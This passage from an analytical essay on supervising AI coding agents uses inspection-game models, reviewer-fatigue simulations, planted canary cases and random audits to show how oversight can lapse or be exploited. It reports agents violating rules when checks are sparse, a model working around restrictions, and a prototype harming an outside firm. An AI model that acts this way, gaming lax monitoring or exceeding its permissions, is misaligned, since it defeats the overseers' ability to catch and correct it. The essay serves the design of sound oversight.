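Rare disasters also change the equilibrium. The team loses 20 from an ordinary undetected violation. If each undetected violation also has a one-in-1,000 chance of causing a disaster that loses the team one million, the average loss rises to about 1,020. Checking is then worthwhile whenever the agent violates in more than about 0.1 percent of tasks, and undetected violations at equilibrium fall from 0.04 to about 0.0008 per task. But the agent's payoffs haven't changed, so if the team's check rate rises on the same schedule,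 the slow start still produces 90 violations. Those 90 would make up more than half of the total until about task 115,000. A team that knew the stakes would presumably start with more checks, but a safety case that relies on high stakes to support a claim of low harm at equilibrium has to show that the team's early behavior also reflects those stakes.

### Are early phases safer?

A developer could reply that this arithmetic overstates the harm from the early phase. New systems usually start with a few users and minor tasks, and people watch an unfamiliar system closely, so violations in this phase would do the least damage.

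Giving agents fewer tasks a day reduces undetected violations if the team takes a fixed number of days to adjust. With a time constant of 20 days, a team that gives its agents 1,000 tasks a day has about 9,000 undetected violations before the check rate passes 20 percent. At 10 tasks a day, it has about 90. But if the team learns only from completed tasks, and needs 206 of them, a smaller pilot spreads the same 90 violations over more days. Restricting the agent to minor tasks reduces the damage in either case, but the team then has to find out whether what it learned still applies when the agent moves on to more serious work.

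Wariness prevents all 90 violations if the team starts above the 20 percent threshold, but it helps much less if the team starts below it. The checks also have to catch enough dangerous commands to deter this agent, and Anthropic's paid testers caught too few even early in their sessions.

If every new model made people wary again, restarts could reduce harm. A team that had no undetected violations in the first 200 of every 1,000 tasks, and the equilibrium rate of 0.04 per task after that, would average 0.032. It is unclear whether new releases have this effect. The GitHub reviewers' rising approval of agents' code shows no sign of renewed caution, but pooling reviewers by experience would have hidden a brief dip in approval after each update to the agents.

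Limited use alone did not prevent harm in the incidents of 2026. The model mainly responsible for the Hugging Face attack was an internal prototype that OpenAI never intended to release. It had no customers, yet it harmed an outside company. Models with limited access can also have weaker safeguards. Claude Mythos 5.2 is the same underlying model as Fable 5.2 with fewer safeguards in cybersecurity and biology, and Anthropic offers it mainly to organizations it has verified. Each use could therefore do more damage, even though fewer people can use it.

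The reply is most convincing for a team's first agent, if the agent can't do anything irreversible and the team checks enough of its work that the agent doesn't benefit from violations, and finds any violations within days. It is much less convincing when a new model replaces an established one. Fable 5.2 was available to all users from the start, and a team that switches to a new version can give it a full day's work on the first day, when reviewers have already become less careful from working with the previous version.

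## Reducing the harm before behavior settles

### A strict start

In the slow start, the team's check rate began at 2 percent and took 206 tasks to pass 20 percent, the threshold above which the agent no longer gains by violating. If the team had checked 25 percent of tasks from the beginning, it would have made about 52 checks over those 206 tasks instead of 26, and the agent would never have had an incentive to violate. The 26 extra checks would have prevented about 90 undetected violations. The team loses as much from each undetected violation as it does from making 20 checks.

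The team has to guess the threshold, because it doesn't know what the agent gains from a violation or how many violations its checks miss. Guessing too low is much worse than guessing too high. Suppose the team checks 25 percent of tasks but the threshold is 30 percent. The agent keeps violating in half of all tasks, and 77 violations get through in 206 tasks, not many fewer than in the slow start. If the team guesses too high, the only loss is from the extra checks. Even if it checks all 206 tasks, its total loss is 206, the same as at equilibrium over that period.

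A team unsure of the threshold should therefore check tasks at the top of the plausible range. If it considers every threshold between 10 and 40 percent equally likely, it does best by checking 40 percent of tasks, which loses 0.4 per task. Checking 25 percent would lose an average of 4 per task.

These numbers assume that the agent stops violating as soon as violations no longer benefit it. An agent that learns gradually needs a wider margin. Under the replicator rule with η = 0.01, an agent that starts by violating in half of all tasks adjusts as follows.

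| Check rate | Tasks until the agent violates in only 1% | Checks by then | Undetected violations by then |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2%, rising towards 30% (the slow start) | 1,480 | 388 | 364 |
| 25% throughout | 1,838 | 460 | 205 |
| 30% throughout | 919 | 276 | 96 |
| 50% throughout | 306 | 153 | 23 |
| 100% throughout | 115 | 115 | 0 |

The agent's incentive to comply grows as the check rate rises further above the threshold. A rate of 25 percent is only slightly above it, so the agent improves very slowly. Checking every task takes the fewest checks in total because the strict phase ends much sooner.

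A strict start can also fail completely. At the catch rate of Anthropic's paid testers, 89 violations would get through in 206 tasks even if the team checked every task. A strict start doesn't deter honest mistakes either. If the agent oversteps by mistake in 3 percent of tasks, or about six of the 206, a team that checks a quarter of the tasks catches one or two of the mistakes.

Keeping up the checks afterwards is harder. A team that keeps checking 21 percent of tasks loses 0.21 per task, about a fifth of its loss at equilibrium, and has no violations as long as the agent responds. But since the checks never find anything, the team is tempted to cut them. In *Inspection games*, Avenhaus, Von Stengel and Zamir (2002) call the remedy *leadership*, in which the inspector announces a strategy and commits to it. For the team, this could be a rule against reviewers lowering the check rate just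 because recent checks were clean. The rule deters the agent only if the agent's training or instructions reflect it.

von Stengel's model shows that a strict start can be the wrong choice when the number of checks is fixed in advance. His inspector spreads a limited number of inspections over a longer series of periods, and the other side can see when an inspection takes place. If the inspector commits to a suitable random schedule, the other side obeys the rules for as long as inspections remain. Once they run out, it is free to violate in every remaining period. With one inspection for ten periods, and a penalty of four times the gain, the inspector should inspect in the first period with a probability of only 1/14, or about 7 percent. If the inspection is still unused, the probability rises to 1/6 by the ninth period, and the inspector always inspects in the tenth. A team with a fixed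 review budget should therefore hold some of it back if the agent can tell when the budget is gone.

### Limiting the volume

People learn from the cases they check, while harm grows with the number of cases the agent runs. A team can therefore reduce harm without learning less by giving the agent less work and checking a larger share of it.

For example, suppose the agent commits a violation in 2 percent of tasks and the team can check 50 tasks a day. If the agent runs 1,000 tasks a day, the team checks 5 percent of them, so on average it catches one violation and misses 19. If the agent runs only 100, the team checks half of them and on average catches one violation and misses one. Cutting the agent's work to a tenth therefore cuts undetected violations to about a twentieth.

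With the limit, the agent does 900 fewer tasks a day. Preventing 18 undetected violations saves the team 360, or 0.4 for each task not done, so the limit is worthwhile only if an average task is worth less than 0.4 to the team (40 percent of the price of a check). If the agent committed violations in half of all tasks, the break-even value would be 10. A limit therefore makes most sense while the violation rate is unknown and might be high, or when a violation could do far more damage than usual.

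If the violations depend on the team's incentives, raising the check rate from 5 to 50 percent also moves the team above the threshold, so the agent should begin to comply.

The team should choose the 100 tasks at random from the full workload. If it gives the agent only easy ones, the clean record will be little evidence of how the agent handles the rest. With a volume limit, the team also learns less from incidents it would notice without checking, such as a service that stops working. If these occur once in 10,000 tasks, the team sees one about every ten days at full volume and about every hundred days at a tenth of that volume.

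### Changing one side at a time

Reviewers can learn how an agent behaves more easily if the agent isn't changing at the same time. The obvious way to arrange this is to keep the same model until the reviewers have adjusted. Theorists have studied a general version, in which one side learns much more slowly than the other.

*Who Leads and Who Follows in Strategic Classification?* (Zrnic, Mazumdar and colleagues, 2021) analyzes a decision-maker, such as the operator of a spam filter, and people who adapt to its decisions, such as spammers. The side that updates more often makes many small changes between the slower side's updates. If it makes enough changes, it ends up close to its best response, so the slower side is in effect choosing first, knowing how the other will react. Game theorists call the side that chooses first the *leader*, the other side the *follower*, and the result a *Stackelberg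 equilibrium*. If the operator leaves a filter in place for months, spammers adapt to it, so the operator leads. If the operator retrains the filter every few hours and spammers change their emails once a week, the spammers lead, and they do best by choosing emails that will work against the retrained filter.

For oversight, it matters a great deal which side moves slowly. In the software team's game, the outcomes are these:

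| Who leads | What happens | Undetected violations per task | Team's loss per task |
|---|---|---|---|
| Team | Team checks just over 20% of tasks, agent complies | 0 | 0.20 |
| Neither | Both play the equilibrium | 0.04 | 1.00 |
| Agent | Agent violates in just under 5% of tasks, team stops checking | 0.05 | 1.00 |

Keeping the model fixed while reviewers adjust makes the agent the leader. The last row is not a forecast, because a fixed model's violation rate isn't set in anticipation of the reviewers' reaction. But a developer could produce a similar result by comparing several models after their reviewers had adjusted and keeping the one that earned the most. That comparison would favor models whose violations are just rare enough for reviewers to stop checking.

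Zrnic and colleagues describe how a slow side can exploit a fast one. Ride-hailing drivers have sometimes gone offline together, waited for the pricing algorithm to respond to the apparent shortage by raising fares, and then come back. An overseer who reacts quickly and predictably to every change in the agent's record could be exploited in the same way. But in the examples Zrnic and colleagues study, both sides often do better when the decision-maker is the fast side. An overseer therefore can't decide which side to hold fixed from the general theory alone, because the answer depends on the payoffs.

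Letting reviewers adjust how often they check works well for a fixed model that violates often. Suppose the model violates in half of all tasks, and the team learns by the replicator rule with η = 0.01 from a starting check rate of 2 percent. The check rate climbs to almost 100 percent, and the team misses only about 22 violations in total. This assumes that the team finds out about the violations it missed. If the model instead violates in 2 percent of tasks, the team stops checking, and the violations continue for as long as the model is in use.

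These guarantees are weaker than they may sound. *Convergence of Learning Dynamics in Stackelberg Games*, a 2019 paper, requires the ratio between the two learning rates to shrink to zero, so that the slow side is almost still relative to the fast one. Most of the results Zrnic and colleagues prove concern averages over many rounds, often in the limit where the fast side makes infinitely many updates for each one by the slow side. They show that a fixed number of updates can be enough under stronger assumptions, provided the fast side continues from where it left off. If something reset the fast side after every update by the slow side, as replacing the reviewers at every policy change would, the extra loss could keep growing in proportion to the number of updates.

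The simulations ran for 50,000 updates of the slow side, each followed by 100 or 200 updates of the fast side. If the slow side were a team that revised its policy once a week, that many updates would take about 960 years. None of these results limits the harm in the first few rounds.

Learning at two speeds can also end in a mistaken belief. *Convergence and Stability of Coupled Belief–Strategy Learning Dynamics in Continuous Games* (Wu, Amin and Ozdaglar, 2022) studies players who adjust their behavior quickly while a shared estimate of the payoffs changes slowly. It proves that both the behavior and the estimate settle under certain conditions. The final estimate is correct about what the players do, but it can be wrong about options that nobody takes. For example, a team that believes uploads are safe and never checks them may never find out otherwise. When each player has a finite number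 of options, occasionally trying the others at random is enough to correct such errors. A team should therefore keep checking a few actions of every type, including those it considers safe.

A team can avoid changing the model and the reviewers in the same month, and it can skip some releases. With a one-week time constant, switching models every 120 days instead of every 60 reduces undetected violations from about 0.09 to 0.06 per task. However, a team that skips releases also misses improvements, including some to safety. Anthropic's newer models, for example, behaved much better than Mythos 5 in the simulated incident. A team should not keep a model with a known and serious flaw to give its reviewers time to adjust.

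### Keeping reviewers attentive

Strict oversight at the start does little good if reviewers soon stop reading what they approve. After finding that approval rates rose with experience, Yu and colleagues proposed rotating reviewers so that nobody reviews too large a share of an agent's work, giving long runs of approvals a second inspection, and showing reviewers how their approval rate has changed alongside data on defects found later. Mitchell and colleagues add enforced breaks, shifts for long tasks, and *canaries*, which are errors planted in an agent's output to see whether the reviewer notices. Neither group tested these measures on people who oversee AI agents.

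The benefit of rotation depends on how quickly scrutiny declines and whether it recovers. If scrutiny declines exponentially, as fast as the paid testers' did, and a break restores it completely, reviewers would catch about 13 percent of violations on average with a break after every 20 prompts, and about 6 percent with a break after every 100. Anthropic didn't test whether breaks restore scrutiny.

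The decline over months is harder to stop. If four reviewers share the work, each gains experience a quarter as fast, so the decline takes four times as long but can go just as far. Moving reviewers from one agent to another may not stop it either. Yu and colleagues found that, among people who had reviewed the work of at least two agents, approval rates rose by roughly 9 to 10 points for each of three agents. This suggests that the change lies more in the reviewer than in any one agent, though the sample was small and the rate fell for a fourth agent. Reviewing code written by people might be a better break, since approval of such code did not rise.

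With rotation, a new reviewer also has to learn which of the agent's actions are risky, and the team may lose some trust that was justified. A team could reduce these drawbacks by having the departing reviewer pass on a list of past violations.

Audits of consecutive approvals need a threshold that suits the kind of review. GitHub reviewers who approve 42 percent of pull requests would approve ten in a row by chance only about once in 5,300 attempts, so a run of ten is worth investigating. Claude Code users approve 97 percent of permission prompts, which gives them a 22 percent chance of approving any 50 in a row, so an alarm set at 50 would go off often. Audits happen after the action has taken effect, so they can lead to repairs and better reviewing but can't prevent irreversible damage.

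Canaries measure reviewers' attention directly, and a reviewer who misses one can be given a break or retrained. They may also keep reviewers alert by making violations less rare, but the effect could be brief. In the experiment by Dissanayake and colleagues, the extra alertness after a visible failure seemed to disappear after a single correct task. If that holds more widely, planting an error in one of every 20 tasks would make reviewers more alert for only about one task in 20. The planted action must also be harmless if a reviewer approves it.

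Mitchell and colleagues warn that all such monitoring is workplace surveillance, and that employers could use the data to judge performance. They also cite Goodhart's law, which says that a measure loses its value once people have a reason to influence it. For example, a reviewer who knows that long approval runs lead to an audit can occasionally reject something minor to avoid one, and a reviewer who knows about the canaries can learn to recognize them without reading anything else more carefully.

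The wording of reviewers' comments is not a reliable substitute. *Beyond Lexical Metrics* (2026) examined about 26,900 comments from the same GitHub dataset. Approval rates rose with experience, but the paper found no significant steady decline in how varied, technically specific or constructive the comments were. A team monitoring only these features could have concluded that scrutiny hadn't changed.

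### When more review makes things worse

Several of these measures give people more to review, and reviewers miss more when they are tired. Turan (2026) simulates this trade-off in *Oversight Has a Capacity*. An automated guard gives each proposed action a risk score from 0 to 100. Actions below a chosen score go ahead, and the guard *escalates* the rest to a human reviewer. The simulation uses 125 actions, mostly difficult cases, and Turan labeled 83 of them as dangerous.

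The simulated reviewer catches every dangerous action among the first 25 cases. After that, the chance of catching one falls by 2 percentage points with each further case, until it reaches 20 percent at case 65 and stays there. The number of cases before the decline begins is the reviewer's *capacity*. For three capacities, the results were:

| Capacity | Best share of actions to escalate | Dangerous actions that get through at that share | Dangerous actions that get through if all are escalated |
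|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 64% | 56% | 69% |
| 25 | 64% | 42% | 57% |
| 50 | 72% | 22% | 39% |

With a capacity of 25, escalating everything lets through about 47 of the 83 dangerous actions, compared with 35 when the guard escalates 64 percent. If the reviewer never tired, escalating everything would let none through.

The harm occurs because harmless cases tire the reviewer before a dangerous one arrives, so escalating less helps only if the guard is good at picking out harmless actions. If the guard chose at random, escalating more would still catch more dangerous actions on average, because even a tired reviewer in this model catches one in five. These results therefore don't support less review for a team that has no reliable way to rank actions by risk.

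Turan stresses that the fatigue curve is assumed, not measured in people. It has reviewers start out perfect, which is clearly too optimistic, since the paid testers missed most dangerous commands even early in a session. The set of actions is also small, and one person decided which were dangerous. When Turan had a language model label the actions in three roles, it labeled 45 of them safe in the cautious role and 87 in the pragmatic one. If human reviewers differ as much, rotating them also changes which actions count as violations.

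In the model, a strict start can fail for the software team if its reviewer has too much to check. Suppose the agent runs 1,000 tasks a day and one reviewer checks 250 of them. The reviewer is fully reliable for the first 25 checks and then gets worse, so the 250 checks catch only as many violations as about 86 perfect ones would. The effective check rate is 8.6 percent, far below the 20 percent needed to stop the agent from gaining by violating. If reviewers recover overnight, the team could solve the problem with ten reviewers, or by cutting the agent's work to 100 tasks a day so that one reviewer can check 25 of them while fresh. A strict start and a volume limit therefore work best together.

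The team can also use its reviewers' attention more carefully. Mitchell and colleagues suggest defining in advance what an agent may do without approval, letting software check whatever doesn't require judgment, and having reviewers look at a complete unit of work instead of each small step. Reviewing in batches reduces interruptions, but it only suits actions the team can still undo when the batch is finished.

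### How much early exposure is justified?

Developers can object that too much caution at the start only postpones the harm. Some failures appear only when people use a system for real work, so somebody has to deploy it to find them. This is the argument for *iterative deployment*, in which a developer releases a system and uses what goes wrong to improve it.

There is good reason to accept the premise. Mitchell and colleagues point out that agents are meant to work in many settings without step-by-step instructions, so nobody can list every sequence of actions they might take or every way they might fail. Thorough testing of long tasks is also too expensive for most organizations that use agents. When OpenAI used its long-running model internally, it found failures that its existing tests had missed. However, Mitchell and colleagues conclude that people need to supervise agents while they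 work, which isn't an argument for deploying them widely at once.

The premise justifies some early exposure, but the amount should depend on how quickly the team can find failures. Suppose a failure occurs in one of every 500 tasks. If the agent runs 1,000 tasks a day and nobody looks at the records for 30 days, the failure occurs about 60 times. If the team instead starts with 100 tasks, examines all of them, and doubles the number each time it finds nothing, the failure occurs about 1.5 times on average before the team stops to fix it. For much rarer failures, the average stays close to 1.4. This is because the team has usually run few tasks by the time a common failure shows up, and a rare failure does little harm until the team has run many.

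This works only if the team examines each stage before starting the next. If the team finds only half of the failures, about twice as many occur before it notices one. At 50 tasks a day, examining the 1,500 tasks in the first four stages takes 30 days, half of a 60-day release. Even then, there is a 5 percent chance that a failure with a rate of one in 500 tasks hasn't occurred. A failure that occurs once in 100,000 tasks will almost certainly not appear in 1,500 tasks. The team can prepare for such failures only by limiting the damage they could do, for instance by not giving the agent access to the only copy of a database.

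Whether testing reveals a failure can depend on the conditions as well as the number of tasks. OpenAI's model worked around restrictions during long sessions, and one of Anthropic's agents tried to publish a report after an upload had failed. A thousand short tasks in which everything works might reveal neither problem. Even a small early deployment can include long sessions, missing permissions and broken tools. The team can create many of these conditions in an isolated copy of its systems, where a violation does no harm.

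## Testing whether behavior has settled

A team will not keep up a strict start or a volume limit forever, so it eventually has to decide when the transient is over. A flat graph shows only that behavior is changing slowly, which can also happen in the middle of a slow transient. In Roth and Erev's simulated ultimatum game, play almost stopped changing long before it came near the predicted equilibrium.

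### Choosing measures and comparing windows

The team should write down what it will measure, and how large a change would matter, before it looks at any results. Otherwise someone who wants to end the strict phase can pick whichever measure happens to be flat as evidence that behavior has settled. Four measures cover most of what the team needs.

| Measure | How to count it | How it can mislead |
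|---|---|---|
| Check rate | Share of the agent's actions that reviewers examine | Logs may count unread approvals as checks |
| Approval rate | Share of reviewed actions that reviewers approve | It rises if the agent improves and also if reviewers stop looking closely |
| Violations found per check | Violations found, divided by the number of checks | It falls if reviewers miss more |
| Detection of planted cases | Share of deliberately planted violations that reviewers stop | It is too high if planted cases look artificial |

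The approval rate is the hardest measure to interpret on its own, as the GitHub study by Yu and colleagues showed. The team should also count how often reviewers reject harmless actions, because a reviewer who rejects everything detects every planted case.

The team then divides its record into separate windows, such as successive months, and compares them. A running average would be slower to show a change in behavior because it includes older data.

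Comparing windows can also miss changes. If play cycles, as it does in the replicator version of the team's game, windows exactly one cycle long will look identical however widely the check rate swings. The team should therefore also compare the weeks within each window.

The comparison has to start again after any change of model, tools or reviewers. The team can keep the earlier data as a baseline, but it shouldn't fill a window with data from both before and after the change.

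### How many planted cases a window needs

Suppose reviewers detect 90 percent of planted violations in one window, and the team wants to notice if this falls to 70 percent. Hickey, Grant and colleagues (2018), in *Statistical primer*, give a standard formula for comparing two proportions p and r, whose average is m:

n = [1.96 × √(2m(1 − m)) + 0.84 × √(p(1 − p) + r(1 − r))]² / (p − r)²

Here n is the number of cases in each window. The 1.96 sets the significance level at 5 percent, so the team will see a "change" in about one comparison in 20 when nothing has changed. The 0.84 sets the power at 80 percent, which is the chance of noticing a real fall of this size. With p = 0.9, r = 0.7 and m = 0.8,

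n = [1.96 × √0.32 + 0.84 × √0.30]² / 0.04 ≈ 61.5,

so each window needs 62 planted cases.

Hickey and colleagues note that halving the difference to be detected roughly quadruples the sample needed. The increase is slightly smaller here. Detecting a fall from 90 to 80 percent takes about 200 cases per window, and detecting a fall from 90 to 85 percent takes about 690.

If the team examines 50 tasks a day and one in 20 contains a planted violation, collecting the 62 cases for each window takes about 25 days, so two windows take up 50 days of a 60-day release. The team can collect cases faster by planting more violations or pooling its reviewers, but pooling hides changes in individual reviewers' performance. If one of ten reviewers goes from catching 90 percent of planted violations to catching 20 percent and the others stay at 90, the pooled rate falls only to 83 percent.

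Comparing only neighboring windows can also miss a gradual decline. If the detection rate falls by 5 percentage points per window, from 90 to 70 percent over five windows, each comparison between neighboring windows has a 9 to 13 percent chance of revealing the decline. Comparing the fifth window with the first has an 80 percent chance. The team should compare each new window with both the previous one and the earliest one since the last restart.

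Finding no significant difference doesn't establish that nothing changed. Even if reviewers detect 90 percent of 62 cases in both windows, the 95 percent confidence interval for the change runs from a fall of about 11 points to a rise of about 11. To exclude a fall of more than 5 points, the team would need about 280 cases per window, and the two detection rates would still have to be identical. A team that can't collect that many cases should report how large a change it could have missed.

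Airports have long used planted cases. Many project stored images of guns, knives or bombs onto X-ray images of real baggage, partly because real threats are so rare that screeners would otherwise get little feedback. At many airports in the European Union, screeners who fall below a minimum detection rate have to retrain and pass a test before they return to work.

*How Realistic Is Threat Image Projection for X-ray Baggage Screening?* (Riz à Porta, Sterchi and Schwaninger, 2022) examined how convincing these images are. Screeners at the airport it studied detected 88 percent of the projected threats. But when 51 screeners rated a sample of 600 images, they judged 34 percent to have a visible flaw or an implausible scene, such as a gun lying on top of a small purse. The share was 65 percent for images of loose items in a tray and 8 percent for images of bags.

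If screeners had detected all the unrealistic images, an overall rate of 88 percent would mean that they detected only about 82 percent of the realistic ones. Planted agent actions can also be unrealistic. A command to delete a database during a task about button colors may be easy to spot for reasons that don't apply to real violations. Planting cases can also raise the detection rate itself, because people detect rare targets less often than common ones. A rate measured while many cases are being planted may therefore overstate detection after the team stops planting them.

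### How the record can improve as safety gets worse

A team that doesn't plant cases will probably rely on the number of violations it finds. This number falls when the agent behaves better, but also when reviewers check less or miss more. In the following example, all three change between the first month and the third.

| | First month | Third month |
|---|---|---|
| Tasks | 10,000 | 10,000 |
| Violations | 200 | 400 |
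| Tasks checked | 2,000 | 500 |
| Chance that a check catches a violation | 90% | 40% |
| Violations found | 36 | 8 |
| Violations found per 100 checks | 1.8 | 1.6 |
| Undetected violations | 164 | 392 |

The team's recorded incidents have fallen by more than three quarters, while undetected violations have more than doubled. The team knows how many tasks it checked and how many violations it found, so it can calculate the violations found per check. This corrects for checking fewer tasks, but not for checking them less carefully, so the rate still falls slightly.

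Random audits can correct this. An auditor thoroughly examines a random sample of all tasks, including those that no reviewer checked. Suppose the auditor examines 500 tasks from each month and misses nothing. On average, they will find 10 violations in the first month's sample and 20 in the third's. At the third month's rate, 10,000 tasks would contain 400 violations. The reviewers caught 8 of them, so 392 went undetected.

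Chance still matters with samples this small. Twenty violations in 500 tasks is compatible with a true rate anywhere between about 2.5 and 6 percent. Reliably distinguishing a 2 percent rate from a 4 percent rate would again take about 1,140 tasks from each month.

The sample also has to be random. An auditor who picks suspicious-looking tasks will find more violations per task, but can't use that rate to estimate how many the other tasks contain. Auditors can become careless too, so some planted cases should reach them.

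The team still needs planted cases when it runs audits. Of the 500 tasks audited in the third month, reviewers would have checked only about 25, and these would contain one violation on average, which is far too few to estimate how often reviewers catch violations. Planted cases provide that estimate. The team can then correct its own record by dividing the 1.6 violations found per 100 checks by the detection rate of 0.4, which gives 4 violations per 100 tasks. This works if reviewers choose which tasks to check at random and the planted violations are as hard to spot as real ones. If the corrected record and the audit disagree, at least one of those conditions has probably failed.

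### Long calm before a sudden shift

Even perfectly accurate measurements can stay flat for most of a transient. *Inertial Coordination Games* (Koh, Li and Uzui, 2025) studies a large population whose members gain by doing what others did recently, such as depositors deciding whether to leave their money in a bank. In each period, every player chooses between a safe action with payoff c and a risky action whose payoff is θ plus the share of players who took the risky action in the previous period. Nobody knows θ, which represents something like the bank's soundness, but everyone receives a new private signal about it each period.

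In one simulation by Koh and colleagues, c is 1, θ is 0.6 and the initial share of players taking the risky action is 0.2. The risky action is at first worth 0.6 + 0.2 = 0.8, which is less than c, so players who know θ well avoid it. But if half of the players took it, it would be worth 1.1. Koh and colleagues prove that when signals keep arriving with the same precision, play always settles on the action that is better when players are evenly split, which here is the risky one.

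Players take the risky action when their estimate of θ is above a threshold, which starts at 0.8. A player whose estimate equals the previous period's threshold expects that about half of the others were above it, and therefore prefers the risky action. This lowers the threshold a little each period. If signals are precise, almost everyone's estimate is close to 0.6, so hardly anyone changes behavior until the threshold gets there, when nearly everyone changes at once.

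With signals whose standard deviation is 0.01, the equations imply that fewer than 1 percent of players take the risky action from period 1 until about period 245, and more than 99 percent do by about period 260. With signals a hundred times noisier, the share rises gradually, from 42 percent in period 1 to about 84 percent in period 100. Koh and colleagues prove in general that, with sufficiently precise signals, play stays near one action for most of the transition and then shifts abruptly. They add that economists often attribute such jumps to a shock or to new public information, although neither is necessary.

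The theorem assumes that players gain by matching each other, so it doesn't apply to the inspection game between one overseer and one agent, where the agent gains by violating when the overseer doesn't check. The theorem fits a large group of reviewers better, if each finds careful review worthwhile only when enough colleagues are also careful. That could happen where managers compare reviewers' speed, but there is no evidence yet that review teams work this way.

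Important conditions can change while visible behavior stays the same. Under the payoffs in the simulations by Bashir and colleagues, most users can stop checking before developers have any reason to become unsafe. A team should therefore track the conditions that keep the agent's behavior safe, such as the check rate and the detection rate for planted cases, even when violations are rare and steady.

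### Long transients in ecology

Ecologists have studied the same problem with real data. *Transient phenomena in ecology* (Hastings, Abbott and colleagues, 2018) defines a *long transient* as a pattern that looks stable for a long time, then gives way to another pattern in much less time than it lasted. Its examples range from laboratory microbes over a few weeks to voles and grouse in Europe over about 30 years. *Long-living transients in ecological models* (Morozov, Feudel and colleagues, 2025) adds that the switch may come without any change in conditions, or long after the change that caused it.

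Behavior can look settled while it is still changing. One cause is what Hastings and colleagues call a *ghost attractor*. The effect is like that of a ball resting in a hollow while the ground slowly deforms. Once the hollow disappears, the ball starts to roll, but it hardly moves while the slope is almost flat. Someone who watches it briefly will conclude that it is still in a hollow.

Hastings and colleagues think this happened in some of the roughly 70 shallow lakes studied in the Netherlands. Low water levels had allowed plants to spread and the water to clear. When the levels rose again, some lakes turned murky immediately, but others stayed clear for more than four years even though clear water was no longer a stable state.

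A check rate could in principle behave like this. Suppose that habituation lowers it, reminders and incidents raise it, and the two almost cancel out when the team checks 25 percent of tasks. If y is the distance from 25 percent, in percentage points, let the check rate change by

−(0.01 + 0.01y²)

points per day. The rate then takes 157 days to fall from 26 to 24 percent, which nobody would notice among ordinary weekly variation. It takes another 59 days to reach the software team's threshold of 20 percent. Only 15 days later it is at 5 percent. (These numbers are invented to show the mechanism, and nobody has found this pattern in reviewers.)

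Theory predicts that some systems recover from disturbances more slowly as they approach a tipping point, and ecologists have used this to develop warning indicators. O'Brien, Deb and colleagues (2023), in *Early warning signals have limited applicability to empirical lake data*, tested these indicators on plankton records from nine lakes. Most did no better than chance, and a recent machine learning model also performed poorly. Indicators that combined several data series did slightly better than those that used one. Few of the abrupt changes were of the type that the theory covers. The records covered 9 to 30 years before any change, much longer than a team's records of a new agent, so a lack of warning signs in a review log is very weak evidence of stability.

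A team can disturb the system on purpose, which is usually difficult with a lake. In the invented example, raising the check rate to 30 percent would reveal little, because the rate would drift back towards 25 percent whether or not 25 percent were stable. Lowering it to 22 percent would be more informative, because a stable rate would recover once reviewers were free to choose again, while this one would keep falling. Lowering the rate is also risky, so a team should try it only while auditors examine the tasks that the reviewers skip.

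The ecological cases are evidence that long transients occur in nature, but they can't show how common such transients are in oversight or how long they would last there. Unlike a lake, an oversight system can get a new model every two months. These frequent restarts may end a calm period before the sudden change arrives, and may also bring the change forward. When ecologists can't tell a transient from an equilibrium, Hastings and colleagues suggest modeling both and testing how much a management plan depends on which is true. A team that has seen three flat months can do the same by asking whether its plan would still be acceptable if the check rate halved in the fourth month, and how soon anyone would notice.

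### Settled but unsafe

Even if the team's measurements have stopped changing for good, the violation rate may still be unacceptable. The Oversight Game's equilibrium without checks, for example, is settled but full of violations. Reviewers who detect a steady 14 percent of planted violations would also pass any test for settling.

A team therefore needs a limit on harm as well as a test for change, and it should set both before looking at the data. For example, it might require that the upper end of the confidence interval for undetected violations stay below 1 percent of tasks. An audit that finds no violations in 299 tasks would just meet this limit, provided the auditor misses none. If audits find violations in 4 percent of tasks in every window, behavior has settled at its equilibrium rate, and waiting longer won't lower it. The team has to change the payoffs, the quality of the checks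 or the agent's permissions.

Behavior may also be steady only because nothing has tested it. If uploads fail on average once in 1,000 tasks, a window of 1,000 tasks has a 37 percent chance of including no failed uploads, and the team would not see how the agent reacts to one. The team should therefore list the conditions under which agents have misbehaved before and count how often each one occurred in every window. If a count is zero, the team should test the agent under that condition before relaxing its checks.
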